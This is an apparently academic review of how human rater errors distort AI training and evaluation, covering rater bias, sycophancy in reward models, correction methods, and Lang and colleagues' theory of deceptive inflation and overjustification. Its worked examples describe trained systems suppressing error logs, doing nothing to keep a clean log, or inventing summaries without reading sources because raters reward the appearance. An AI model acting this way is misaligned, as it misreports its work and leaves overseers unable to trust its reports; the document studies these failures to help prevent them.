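Psychometrics, the science of measuring people by tests, has long studied how people mark essays and spoken answers. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this research to ratings of AI outputs. Severe raters give lower scores than others for the same work, and lenient raters give higher ones. Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality. In a halo effect, a rater's general impression influences the scores for particular qualities.

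Leniency cancels out when one rater compares two outputs. Centrality, the tendency to score near the middle of the scale, shrinks the differences between scores. Both can distort comparisons when different people score different systems, since a system may look good only because its raters were generous.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish correct for this with a model in which the score depends on the rater as well as on the output:

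log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

In the model, quality is a property of the output, difficulty of the criterion (such as accuracy or coherence), and severity of the rater. The threshold measures how reluctant the rater is to go from score k − 1 to score k, which captures centrality. The model was fitted to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles. By raw average, the best AI system was one trained on example summaries. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both it and the summaries written by people. Severe raters had scored the better of those two systems.

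The correction requires raters whose work overlaps. If one group of raters scores only outputs that nobody else has scored, the model cannot separate the harshness of the raters from the quality of the outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their result a proof of concept. They could not estimate one model for all the systems, so they fitted the model to each system separately. The adjusted scores for different systems may therefore not be on the same scale.

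The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer affects their scores for specific qualities, is harder to remove than differences in severity. Hosking and colleagues showed some crowdworkers answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked these off-topic answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. A separate accuracy score may therefore partly measure how much the rater liked the answer. Adjusting for severity would not help if all raters had the same impression, because their shared error would be counted as part of the output's quality.

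### What raters give up for a surface feature

Biases measured in points, coefficients and percentages are hard to compare. The choice formula can express them in units of real quality if it includes both the true utility of an output, U, and the amount of some surface feature, F:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a × (U(A) − U(B)) + b × (F(A) − F(B)))

The coefficient a measures how strongly raters' choices respond to quality, and b measures how strongly they respond to the feature. The ratio b/a is the amount of real quality a rater will give up for one more unit of the feature.

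Suppose raters compare a 300-word research summary of quality 7 with a 600-word one of quality 6. If a is 0.6 per point of quality and b is 0.3 per hundred words, an extra hundred words sways raters as much as half a point of quality. The long summary's net advantage is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.3, so raters choose it 57% of the time. If the two were equally long, they would choose it only 35% of the time. The long summary's quality would have to drop to 5.5 before raters became indifferent.

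A reward model that learns from enough of these choices will score each summary at 0.6U + 0.3F, plus some constant. Dividing by 0.6 gives U + 0.5F, so the long summary gains 1.5 points from its extra 300 words and leads 7.5 to 7. A system trained on these scores gains as much from adding 200 words of padding as from making the summary one point better.

Raters who choose more carefully do not necessarily have a better exchange rate, because beta, the consistency parameter, multiplies a and b alike and leaves their ratio unchanged. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives how agreement with the user affects reward under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and a very flexible reward model. If raters tend to prefer the agreeing answer when only one answer in a pair agrees, agreement earns a higher reward on average.

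Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score on their five-point scale, which gives a rough measure of how raters weigh one error against another. A refusal to answer lowered the score by 0.95 points, a formatting failure by 0.76, a factual error by 0.35 and a misstatement of material in the prompt by 0.21. Raters penalised a formatting failure more than twice as heavily as a factual error. The estimates for factual errors and misstatements may be low partly because they rely on crowdworkers to mark these errors, and crowdworkers miss many of them.

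*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) similarly analyzed an open reward model's scores. Other things equal, a harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, and an eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than an ineloquent one. Eloquence could therefore offset 39% of the penalty for harm (0.81/2.09). In an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on HH-RLHF, eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points and harmlessness lowered it by 0.85. Training on HH-RLHF's human choices, despite their biases, greatly improved the relative weights of harmlessness and eloquence.

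### Ratings without a settled preference

Measuring a bias as an exchange rate assumes that raters know what they want and that appearances distort their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters have no preference to distort. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people give nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people have no opinion but give an answer, called a non-attitude, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

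Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in individual people's ratings in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, which records how people rate chatbot replies, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, which records how harmful people think a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. These are extreme cases, but the median annotator's scores still differed by at least 15 points in 56% of pairs of near-identical items in PRISM and 37% of pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms.

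The team examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored the same reply inconsistently. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real view that had not yet settled.

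In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as 13.19 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The 13-point figure is the difference between the two halves, although it is described in the abstract as the shift in mean ratings caused by this filtering. If the halves are equally large and rate the same prompts, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about half as much.

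The scale could also explain part of the pattern, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, so the flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdicts were right.

When a rater has no settled preference, whether variation in their scores counts as error depends on what determines the output's true utility. If it is determined by checking the output against sources, the variation is ordinary random error. If it is determined by the rater's own reflection, as it may be for judgements of harm or tone, there is no fixed value from which a score of 10 or 100 could differ. Scores can still be averaged, but the average of 87 and 54 is 70.5, which matches neither of the views the rater may have held.

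A person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may simply have a weak preference for A, which the choice formula handles well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right reading when the person weighs legitimate considerations differently in different contexts. They object to reading answers that depend on wording or presentation order the same way, since a reward model should not learn from such answers.

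Many bad labels are simple mistakes. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's data with the preferences of eight highly rated reward models. For 7% of the labels, none of the eight matched the human choice. Among such labels that new annotators also rejected, 64% were mislabelling. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, mislabelling explained only 2% of cases, and differences in taste, criteria and thresholds explained 94%. Checking labels against several reward models can catch mistakes, but it will miss a bias that the models also learned from preference data.

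### Subtracting a known bias

If raters give half a point too much for every hundred words, developers can subtract it. The Chatbot Arena analysis estimates how much style affects each vote and leaves that effect out when ranking models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts a ranking based on an AI judge by fitting a formula to the judge's choices and predicting what they would have been if both answers had been equally long. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

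To make such a correction, developers have to know which features to measure and how much of each feature's effect is undeserved. The second is much harder to find out. Suppose that each extra hundred words adds 0.2 points of useful content to a summary, and that raters add another 0.3 points because it looks thorough. If a short summary is worth 6, one with 300 more words is worth 6.6, but raters give it 7.5, which is 0.9 too high. Without an independent measure of quality, a regression can't separate the two effects, so it attributes the whole 0.5 points per hundred words to length. If developers subtract all of that, the long summary's score falls to 6, which is 0.6 too low and the same as the short summary's.

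The right deduction was 0.3 points per hundred words, but that figure cannot be worked out from the ratings alone. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a written-out explanation may make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Agreement raises the same problem. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer most clearly when the user's claim was valid or contested, so a flat penalty for agreement would heavily penalize answers that correctly confirm what the user said.

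Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the losing answer had too much of an unwanted feature. On average, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% when the feature was agreement with the user and from 12.6% to 17.3% when it was lists. The extra training overcorrected for these two features because the reward models had not favoured them more than people did before it.

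Another approach is to change the reward model internally. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the signal that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing with it. In one reward model, this lowered the rate at which a user's suggestion overturned a correct verdict from 50.0% to 36.2% on general-knowledge questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics questions.

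Developers can intervene more directly if the reward is a weighted sum of readable criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the AI judge that supplied the preferences was following written principles that discourage sycophancy. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. Stronger penalties reduced, but did not eliminate, the influence of the user's stated opinion of a text on how models evaluated it.

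### Trusting suspect choices less

Developers can also keep the formula and give suspect choices less weight, as Horter and colleagues do by lowering beta for them. Beta has to be lowered choice by choice. Suppose three of four people comparing the same two answers fall for a fallacy, and the fourth picks the sound answer. With one beta for everybody, a reward model fits these choices best by scoring the fallacious answer higher by ln 3/beta. That is 1.1 points at beta = 1 and 11 points at beta = 0.1, so lowering beta for everybody widens the gap.

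Now let beta be 0.02 for each of the three suspect choices and 0.98 for the other. When the two scores start out equal, each choice pushes them apart in proportion to its beta. The three suspect choices have a combined push of 0.06, against 0.98 for the other, so the sound answer ends up with the higher score.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known fallacies, with simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, a language model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 67.6% after this training. With any fixed beta, or a random one, accuracy was only about 1.7%.

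The method depends on a language model judge that can recognise the bias in the chosen answer. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model did over 80 percentage points better than one trained with a fixed beta. For the four types on which the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The developers also need some right answers in advance. Horter and colleagues used them to tune the level of suspected bias at which beta dropped, and to correct the judge on types of bias whose direction it tended to get backwards.

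Textbook fallacies suit this method because psychologists have established which answer is wrong. The method may work poorly for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges preferred the more sycophantic of two answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. A judge with that preference might give less weight to human ratings that rightly favour the less sycophantic answer. The judge also can't recognise that a rater chose an unfaithful research summary for its polish unless it detects that the summary is unfaithful. That may require the source check that the rater skipped.

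Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend doing so in cases where long-running experiments have shown that people reason badly, on the assumption that people have a true preference beneath the biased one. That defence is weaker for tone or harmfulness, because no experiment has established the right answer and, if Ghafouri and colleagues are right, some raters have no underlying preference to recover.

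## Outputs that raters cannot check

Subtracting a known bias or giving suspect choices less weight can help when someone can recognise the better output. When no one can, the remedy depends on why they can't.

### Five obstacles

| Obstacle | Example from a research summary | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the work is out of sight | The system found a contrary study and left it out | A record of the search |
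| Checking takes too long | Twenty citations and six minutes | More time per rating |
| Checking needs expertise | The summary trusts a study with the wrong statistical test | A statistician |
| The result shows only later | The summary recommends a line of research | Waiting, or a good prediction |
| Nobody agrees on the criterion | The summary covers many studies briefly instead of a few in depth | A decision about what counts as good |

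When AI systems act as well as write, raters see less of the work. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages that the system read. More time or training would not help these users unless they could also see the pages. By contrast, a rater with twenty citations to check has access to everything and lacks only the time.

When an output's results appear only later, the evidence raters need doesn't exist yet, and spending more money won't provide it. In the simulated shop described earlier, customers rated the chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation, before its consequences were clear. Developers can delay the rating, but if a recommendation takes five years to show results, they will probably have to use a prediction instead. Any mistake in the prediction then becomes part of the rating error.

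A missing criterion differs from an evaluation limit, which, as defined above, assumes that the output has a true utility that the rater cannot determine. If specialists disagree about whether a summary should be broad or deep, H − U has no definite value until somebody picks a standard. Lang and Forré mention a related difficulty, which is that a person may know exactly what a system did and still be unable to express its worth as a number. Asking for comparisons instead of scores makes this easier but does not settle disagreements between people.

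A rater can face several of these obstacles with one output. To judge a summary of a drug trial, a rater might need the trial's unpublished data, a week to go through it, training in medical statistics and ten years of follow-up on the patients. A statistician hired for six minutes would have the training but still lack the data, the time and the follow-up, so the rating would be nearly as unreliable as before.

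### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, software can now do much of the checking that few people have the time or expertise to do. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released a large collection of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems in the collection, from most broad areas of the subject. The model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

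A person can know that such a proof is valid without following it. They still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it says the same thing as the original problem, but this is usually much quicker than checking the argument. If the true utility of a proof is its correctness, the evaluation limit almost disappears.

But a proof's value may come from the understanding it gives rather than from its correctness. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They worry that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could crowd out the slow work of explaining and simplifying ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he expects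 that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them would find uses, some of them practical.

Mathematicians do not fully agree about the criterion either. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, keeps changing. OpenAI has committed to better explanations and citations in later releases, but a proof checker cannot assess either. A developer who wanted to train a system to write illuminating proofs would still need people to judge which ones were illuminating.

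### What the rater sees and believes

Lang and colleagues provide a mathematical theory of what happens when raters cannot see part of a system's work. Let s be a course of events, meaning everything that happened while the system was working. Its true return, written U here, is the total worth of the states the system passed through. The rater sees O(s), where O is an observation function. Quite different courses of events can look the same to the rater.

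The rater then forms a belief about what happened. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the rater gives to a course of events s′ after seeing O(s). The perceived return is the average worth of everything that might have happened, weighted by these probabilities:

H(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × U(s′)

Raters choose between two outputs according to the choice formula from the beginning of this report, applied to perceived returns. The training algorithm is based on the false assumption that raters saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns H, up to a constant, and treats it as the true return. Training then favours whichever policy (the system's way of choosing actions) has the highest average H.

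Lang and colleagues separate errors in the system's favour from errors against it:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, H − U)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, U − H)

For any one course of events, at least one of these errors is zero. A policy that sometimes leads to overrated outcomes and sometimes to underrated ones can have both errors above zero on average. An ideal rater's errors would cancel out if the rater knew the policy, but in this model the rater's belief does not depend on which policy the system has learned.

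### A clean log

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI system installs software and the rater sees only a log. The system first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install a second package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5.

The system can also suppress error messages. The log then shows successful installations but nothing for failed ones. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts an extra r points. Lang and colleagues set r to 1 in their main experiments.

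If the log mentions only the driver, either the system stopped there, for a return of 1, or it failed to install the second package and hid the failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks a hidden failure has a probability of 50% perceives a return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the rater puts the probability at 90%, the perceived return is −4.4. The average returns of the system's three options are as follows.

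| Chance that the installation succeeds | What the system does after the driver | True return | Perceived return, 50% suspicion | Perceived return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Installs and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Installs and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Installs and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
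| 10% | Installs and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. With 50% suspicion, however, training favours hiding errors because that has the highest perceived return. Training favours the best policy when suspicion is 90%.

The system's behaviour changes when suspicion reaches 5/(5 + r), or 83% when r is 1. From an honest error message, the rater learns that the return is −4. Below 83% suspicion, the rater judges a clean log to be better than that, so hiding a failure earns a better rating. A rater who dislikes hidden failures more has a higher r and needs less suspicion to prevent them. When r is 5, the threshold is 50%. Lang and colleagues varied the suspicion and the penalty in simulated training, and the system's behaviour changed exactly at the thresholds the formula gives.

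When the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the driver, but training won't produce that policy however suspicious the rater is. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous clean log. Hiding errors leaves the same log nine times out of ten and a visible success the tenth time, so it always looks better to the rater than stopping. At 50% suspicion, training favours hiding errors. At 90%, it favours attempting the installation and logging any failure, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a log that might conceal one.

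### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name two ways training can go wrong, both defined by comparison with a truly optimal policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the optimal policy and a higher perceived return. Training then rewards it for looking better than it is. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the optimal policy but a lower true return. Such a policy sacrifices real performance to reduce how much raters undervalue it.

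Scott Emmons, one of the paper's co-authors, illustrated both to Filan with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents can see the child cleaning, which slows the work and disturbs the parents while they try to watch television.

Emmons described a process of trial and error in which training reinforces behaviour that happens to give people false beliefs and earn approval. In the installation example, the system only has to suppress errors a few times and receive better ratings. Calling it "deceptive" does not imply that it intends to mislead anyone or models the rater's mind.

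The paper's main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observation. If a policy maximizes perceived return but not true return, and the truly optimal policy does not maximize perceived return, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one.

The proof is short. For every course of events, the rating error equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error:

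H − U = E⁺ − E⁻

The same holds for a policy's averages. The trained policy has a higher perceived return and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so its average rating error, H − U, must be higher. This error equals E⁺ − E⁻, so it can only be higher if E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. If E⁺ is higher, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because its perceived return is also higher. If E⁻ is lower, it shows overjustification, because its true return is also lower.

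The installation example contains each case:

| Chance of success, suspicion | Truly optimal policy | Policy that training favours | Change in E⁺ | Change in E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | +1.5 | 0 |
| 10%, 90% | Stop | Install, log errors | 0 | −5.4 |
| 10%, 50% | Stop | Install, hide errors | +2.7 | −3 |

With a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, the system shows only deceptive inflation. With a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion, it shows only overjustification. With a 10% chance of success and 50% suspicion, it shows both.

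The proof is simple and applies widely because it needs only two policies, one of which looks better but does worse than the other. It doesn't depend on why H differs from U, so finding deceptive inflation in a trained system doesn't show whether its raters were biased or lacked evidence. Lang and colleagues extend the result to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off wherever a system maximises people's opinion of the outcome. The size of the errors can't be determined from the theorem, and an overestimate of a hundredth of a point would satisfy the definition.

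A policy's rating error also does not show how good the policy is. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which raters overestimate the policy that training favours, even though it is the best one available. In other cases they construct, raters underestimate the favoured policy, but a better one was available.

### Proving good work at a cost

A log without errors can also leave the rater unaware that a task succeeded. In Lang and colleagues' second example, the installer logs failures but normally not successes. The system can turn on detailed messages that prove an installation succeeded, but the rater finds them tedious, which lowers the score by 1 point. A success adds 5 points, a failure subtracts 1, and half of all attempts succeed. The best policy is to install without the detailed messages, which scores 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 points on average. Installing with them scores 0.5 × (5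 − 1) − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

A rater who is 90% sure that a clean log means success gives it 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. The system can earn those points by not attempting the installation, which also leaves a clean log and carries no risk of a visible failure. A rater who is only 10% sure gives a clean log 0.5 points, so training favours the detailed messages, and the system gives up half a point of real value to prove that it did the work. Training switches between these two behaviours when the rater is 30% sure. It does not favour quiet installation at any level of trust, because doing nothing always looks better to the rater.

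Doing nothing clearly counts as deceptive inflation here. It also formally counts as overjustification, since the rater slightly underestimates the quiet policy and can't underestimate a system that does nothing. The name "overjustification" fits this case poorly, because the system has not justified anything.

Filan suggested that some overjustification might be welcome because it keeps people informed about a system they have reason to distrust. Emmons agreed that one could see it as a loss accepted for the sake of caution. He also saw it as working against deception, because the same training that rewards a system for hiding its failures rewards it for revealing its successes. Overjustifying does not reduce the system's reward, which depends only on the perceived return, but it gives the people the system works for a worse result.

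### When no way of rating would help

Lang and colleagues also give an example in which nothing the rater could do would help, and it is easy to adapt to research summaries. In both installation examples, by contrast, the rater can be too trusting or too suspicious, which suggests that a wiser rater would fix the problem.

Suppose a system has three options. It can decline to write a summary, which is worth 4. It can write a plausible summary without reading the sources, which is worth 3. Or it can try to read the sources first. Nine times out of ten, this produces a summary worth 8; otherwise, the sources are unavailable and the system declines. Trying to read the sources is the best option, with an average value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6.

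If the rater cannot tell a summary based on the sources from an invented one, both must get the same average rating. If the rater gives every summary 7 and every refusal 4, inventing summaries earns 7 every time, while trying to read the sources earns 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7. If the rater becomes distrustful and gives every summary 3, always declining earns the most. If summaries and refusals get the same rating, all three options earn the same and training does not favour any of them. No pair of ratings makes the best option, trying to read the sources, earn more than both of the others.

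To tell the two kinds of summary apart, the rater has to see something that differs between them, such as a record of which sources the system opened. Without such evidence, a better judge of prose, a larger panel or a more accurate reward model would not help.

### Working back from a known belief

Developers who know what raters saw and believed can use that knowledge to interpret the ratings. In a simple example Emmons gave Filan, a faulty screen swaps red and blue. If a person chooses something blue that looks red on the screen, anyone who knows about the fault can infer that the person prefers red.

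Lang and colleagues prove that this approach has a limit. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs, the ratings may be consistent with many different true returns. They call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of all the changes one could make to the true returns that satisfy two conditions:

- The change leaves the perceived return of every observation the same, so the rater's choices would be the same too.
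- One could produce it by changing the worth of individual states, because the model assumes that a return is a sum over states.

In the paper's notation this is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The matrix **B** turns true returns into perceived ones, and its kernel, ker **B**, contains the changes to the true return that **B** turns into zero. **Γ** adds up the worth of the states, and its image, im **Γ**, contains every return that such a sum can produce. If zero is the only change in both sets, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant, and that constant does not affect which policy is best.

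The first installation example remains ambiguous. When the second package installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the system was suppressing errors. Success is worth 10 points either way. Suppose the rater, on seeing a success, thinks there is a 20% chance that the system was suppressing errors. The ratings then reveal only this average:

0.2 × (worth with suppression) + 0.8 × (worth without suppression) = 10

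The true values, 10 and 10, fit this equation, but so do 50 and 0. A system that learned 50 and 0 would suppress errors at every opportunity, even though its developers had modelled the rater perfectly.

The ambiguity disappears in the second example, where successes are normally silent. The clean log still has two explanations, since the system may have stopped after the first package or silently installed the second as well. But every other log has only one explanation, so its rating reveals its true return. If the first package counts as 1 point, the ratings show that doing nothing is worth 0, failing to install the second package without having the first is worth −1, and failing after installing the first is worth 0.

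Comparing the two failures shows that the first package adds 1 point, so stopping after it must be worth 0 + 1 = 1. If the rater is known to be 90% sure that a clean log means success, and gives it 5.5, the worth x of a quiet success follows from the rating:

0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so x = 6

The developers worked out what an outcome was worth even though the rater never saw it on its own, because other logs contained the missing information.

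Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated settings where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. It found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, a version of the first installation example, the system kept hiding errors because of the remaining ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also describe a case where some of the returns that fit the ratings lead to a worse policy than ordinary training does.

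### Beliefs that vary enough

Real raters do not assign probabilities to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré instead model their beliefs about fewer features, such as the clarity and faithfulness of a summary. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different outputs vary in enough independent ways to cover every combination of features that can actually occur.

In the earlier example, a summary is worth 0.4 times its clarity plus 0.6 times its faithfulness. If a rater believes that every summary is exactly as faithful as it is clear, a summary with a clarity of 8 gets 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 8 = 8, and one with a clarity of 5 gets 5. Even developers who know exactly what the rater believes cannot tell from these ratings whether the rater cares about faithfulness. The ratings show that the two weights add up to 1, but weights of 1 for clarity and 0 for faithfulness would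 fit just as well.

To find out how a rater weighs clarity against faithfulness, developers need some outputs that the rater believes are better on one than on the other. They could show the rater a few clear summaries with the misreported findings marked. If a summary with a clarity of 8 and a known faithfulness of 3 gets a rating of 5, the weights must be 0.4 for clarity and 0.6 for faithfulness. A few fully checked outputs can help developers interpret the ratings of many unchecked ones, if the rater applies the same weights to both.

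Lang and Forré show that a rough model of the rater's beliefs is enough if it can express every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity about the rater's values. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain the features that people care about along with many others. They have not yet tested this preliminary proposal.

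### How far the model reaches

The theory assumes one rater with fixed values, whose choices follow the choice formula exactly. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not choose this way, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Their expectation is plausible for the theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification, which depends only on what training maximises. It is less reassuring for attempts to infer worth from ratings, because these use the exact form of the noise to convert choice frequencies into differences in worth. Pooling raters with different beliefs would add another problem, since they might form different expectations from the same clean log.

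The model also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on what the system says about it. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. Such a report can change what the person believes without changing what happened, so the model doesn't cover it. The model represents a rater's lack of time or expertise only by analogy, as facts that the rater fails to observe.

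The assumption that developers know the rater's belief is probably the hardest to satisfy. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the belief leads to only a small mistake about the true return. How small the first mistake must be depends on the case. In the second installation example, suppose the rater is 90% sure that a clean log means success and the developers assume 85%. They infer that a quiet success is worth 6.3 instead of 6. If the rater is 10% sure and they assume 5%, they infer 11 instead of 6. The second error is larger, even though the developers are off by 5 percentage points both times, because a rater who thinks success is unlikely provides very little information about its worth.

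Raters' beliefs can also change with what they hear about a system. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who believes the trained car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car learns this preference but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. The rater can see the whole route but is mistaken about what the car will be able to do.

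In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues significantly changed people's preferences by priming them with different ideas of the system's abilities. In their simulations, training usually worked best when the rater's belief was close to what the system could achieve, and assuming perfect behaviour often gave worse results. Developers may therefore get better ratings by telling raters what a system can and cannot do, but each time they change that briefing, any model of the raters' beliefs may go out of date.

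## How selecting for high ratings enlarges each error

Raters can judge a random sample of outputs correctly on average and still overestimate the ones they rate highest. Some outputs get a high rating because they are good, and others because the rater overestimated them. Picking the highest-rated outputs therefore selects for rater error as well as quality. How much harm this does depends on whether raters misjudge qualities they can observe or are unable to observe the qualities that matter.

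### The best of 100 summaries

Suppose a system writes 100 research summaries and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Each summary has a visible quality v, such as clarity, and a hidden quality w, such as faithfulness to its sources. It also has a style s, such as a confident tone, which doesn't affect its true utility, U = v + w. The variables v, w and s are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A summary picked at random therefore has an expected utility of 0.

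The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The variances of independent quantities add, so if each component has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of two has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the sum of three has √3, or about 1.73.

A perfect rater, with H = v + w, expects 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 from the winning summary and gets it.

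A rater who sees everything but likes the style has H = v + w + s, and expects the summary to be worth 2.51 × 1.73 = 4.34. The three components affect the rating in the same way, so each contributes a third of it on average, or 1.45. Only v and w add value, so the summary is actually worth 2.90 on average.

If a rater cannot see w, then H = v. The winner's v averages 2.51 and its w averages 0, because the choice did not depend on w, so on average the rater gets the 2.51 they expect.

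A rater who cannot see w and also likes the style gives a rating of H = v + s. When they select the output with the highest rating, they expect it to be worth 3.55, but half of that rating comes from style, so the output is worth 1.77 on average.

| Rater | Expected | Actual | Overestimate | Loss compared with a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3.55 | 3.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees everything, swayed by style | 4.34 | 2.90 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
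| Cannot see w | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cannot see w, swayed by style | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Before selection, the rater swayed by style and the rater who cannot see w are equally inaccurate, because their rating errors, s and −w, both average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. After selection, the rater swayed by style overestimates the winner by an average of 1.4 points and loses 0.7 points of value. The other rater loses more, 1.0 point, but does not overestimate the winner on average. A developer who checked only whether outputs turned out worse than their ratings would therefore miss the larger loss.

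The rater who cannot see w gives each summary a rating equal to the average worth of all the summaries that look the same to them. This is also true of the winning summaries, so on average they are worth what the rater expected. The rater swayed by style counts s as quality, and higher ratings tend to include more s.

A developer who knew about this bias could multiply every rating by two-thirds. This would correctly estimate the winner's expected value at 2.90, but the same summary would win. To get a better summary, the developer has to remove the effect of style from the ratings.

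Random error of the same size would be just as harmful in a single round of ratings, but averaging 25 ratings per summary would then raise the winner's worth from 2.90 to 3.51.

In this example, raters' inability to see the hidden quality w does more harm than their bias toward style only because of the weights chosen. If raters gave style more than 1.41 times the weight they give each real quality, that bias would lower the value of the selected outputs more than being unable to see w would.

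### Hidden quality that falls as visible quality rises

A system with limited time may check its sources less in order to write more clearly. Summaries with more visible quality (v) would then tend to have less hidden quality (w), unlike in the example so far. Suppose w falls on average by k points for each extra point of v. The winner's v still averages 2.51, but its w now averages −k × 2.51, so the summary is worth (1 − k) × 2.51 on average.

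The rater expects 2.51 whatever k is. At k = 0.5 they get 1.25, and at k = 1 they do no better than picking at random. At k = 1.5 they get −1.25, which is worse than picking at random. With k still at 1.5, choosing from 10,000 summaries instead of 100 raises the winner's v to 3.85 and lowers its worth to −1.93.

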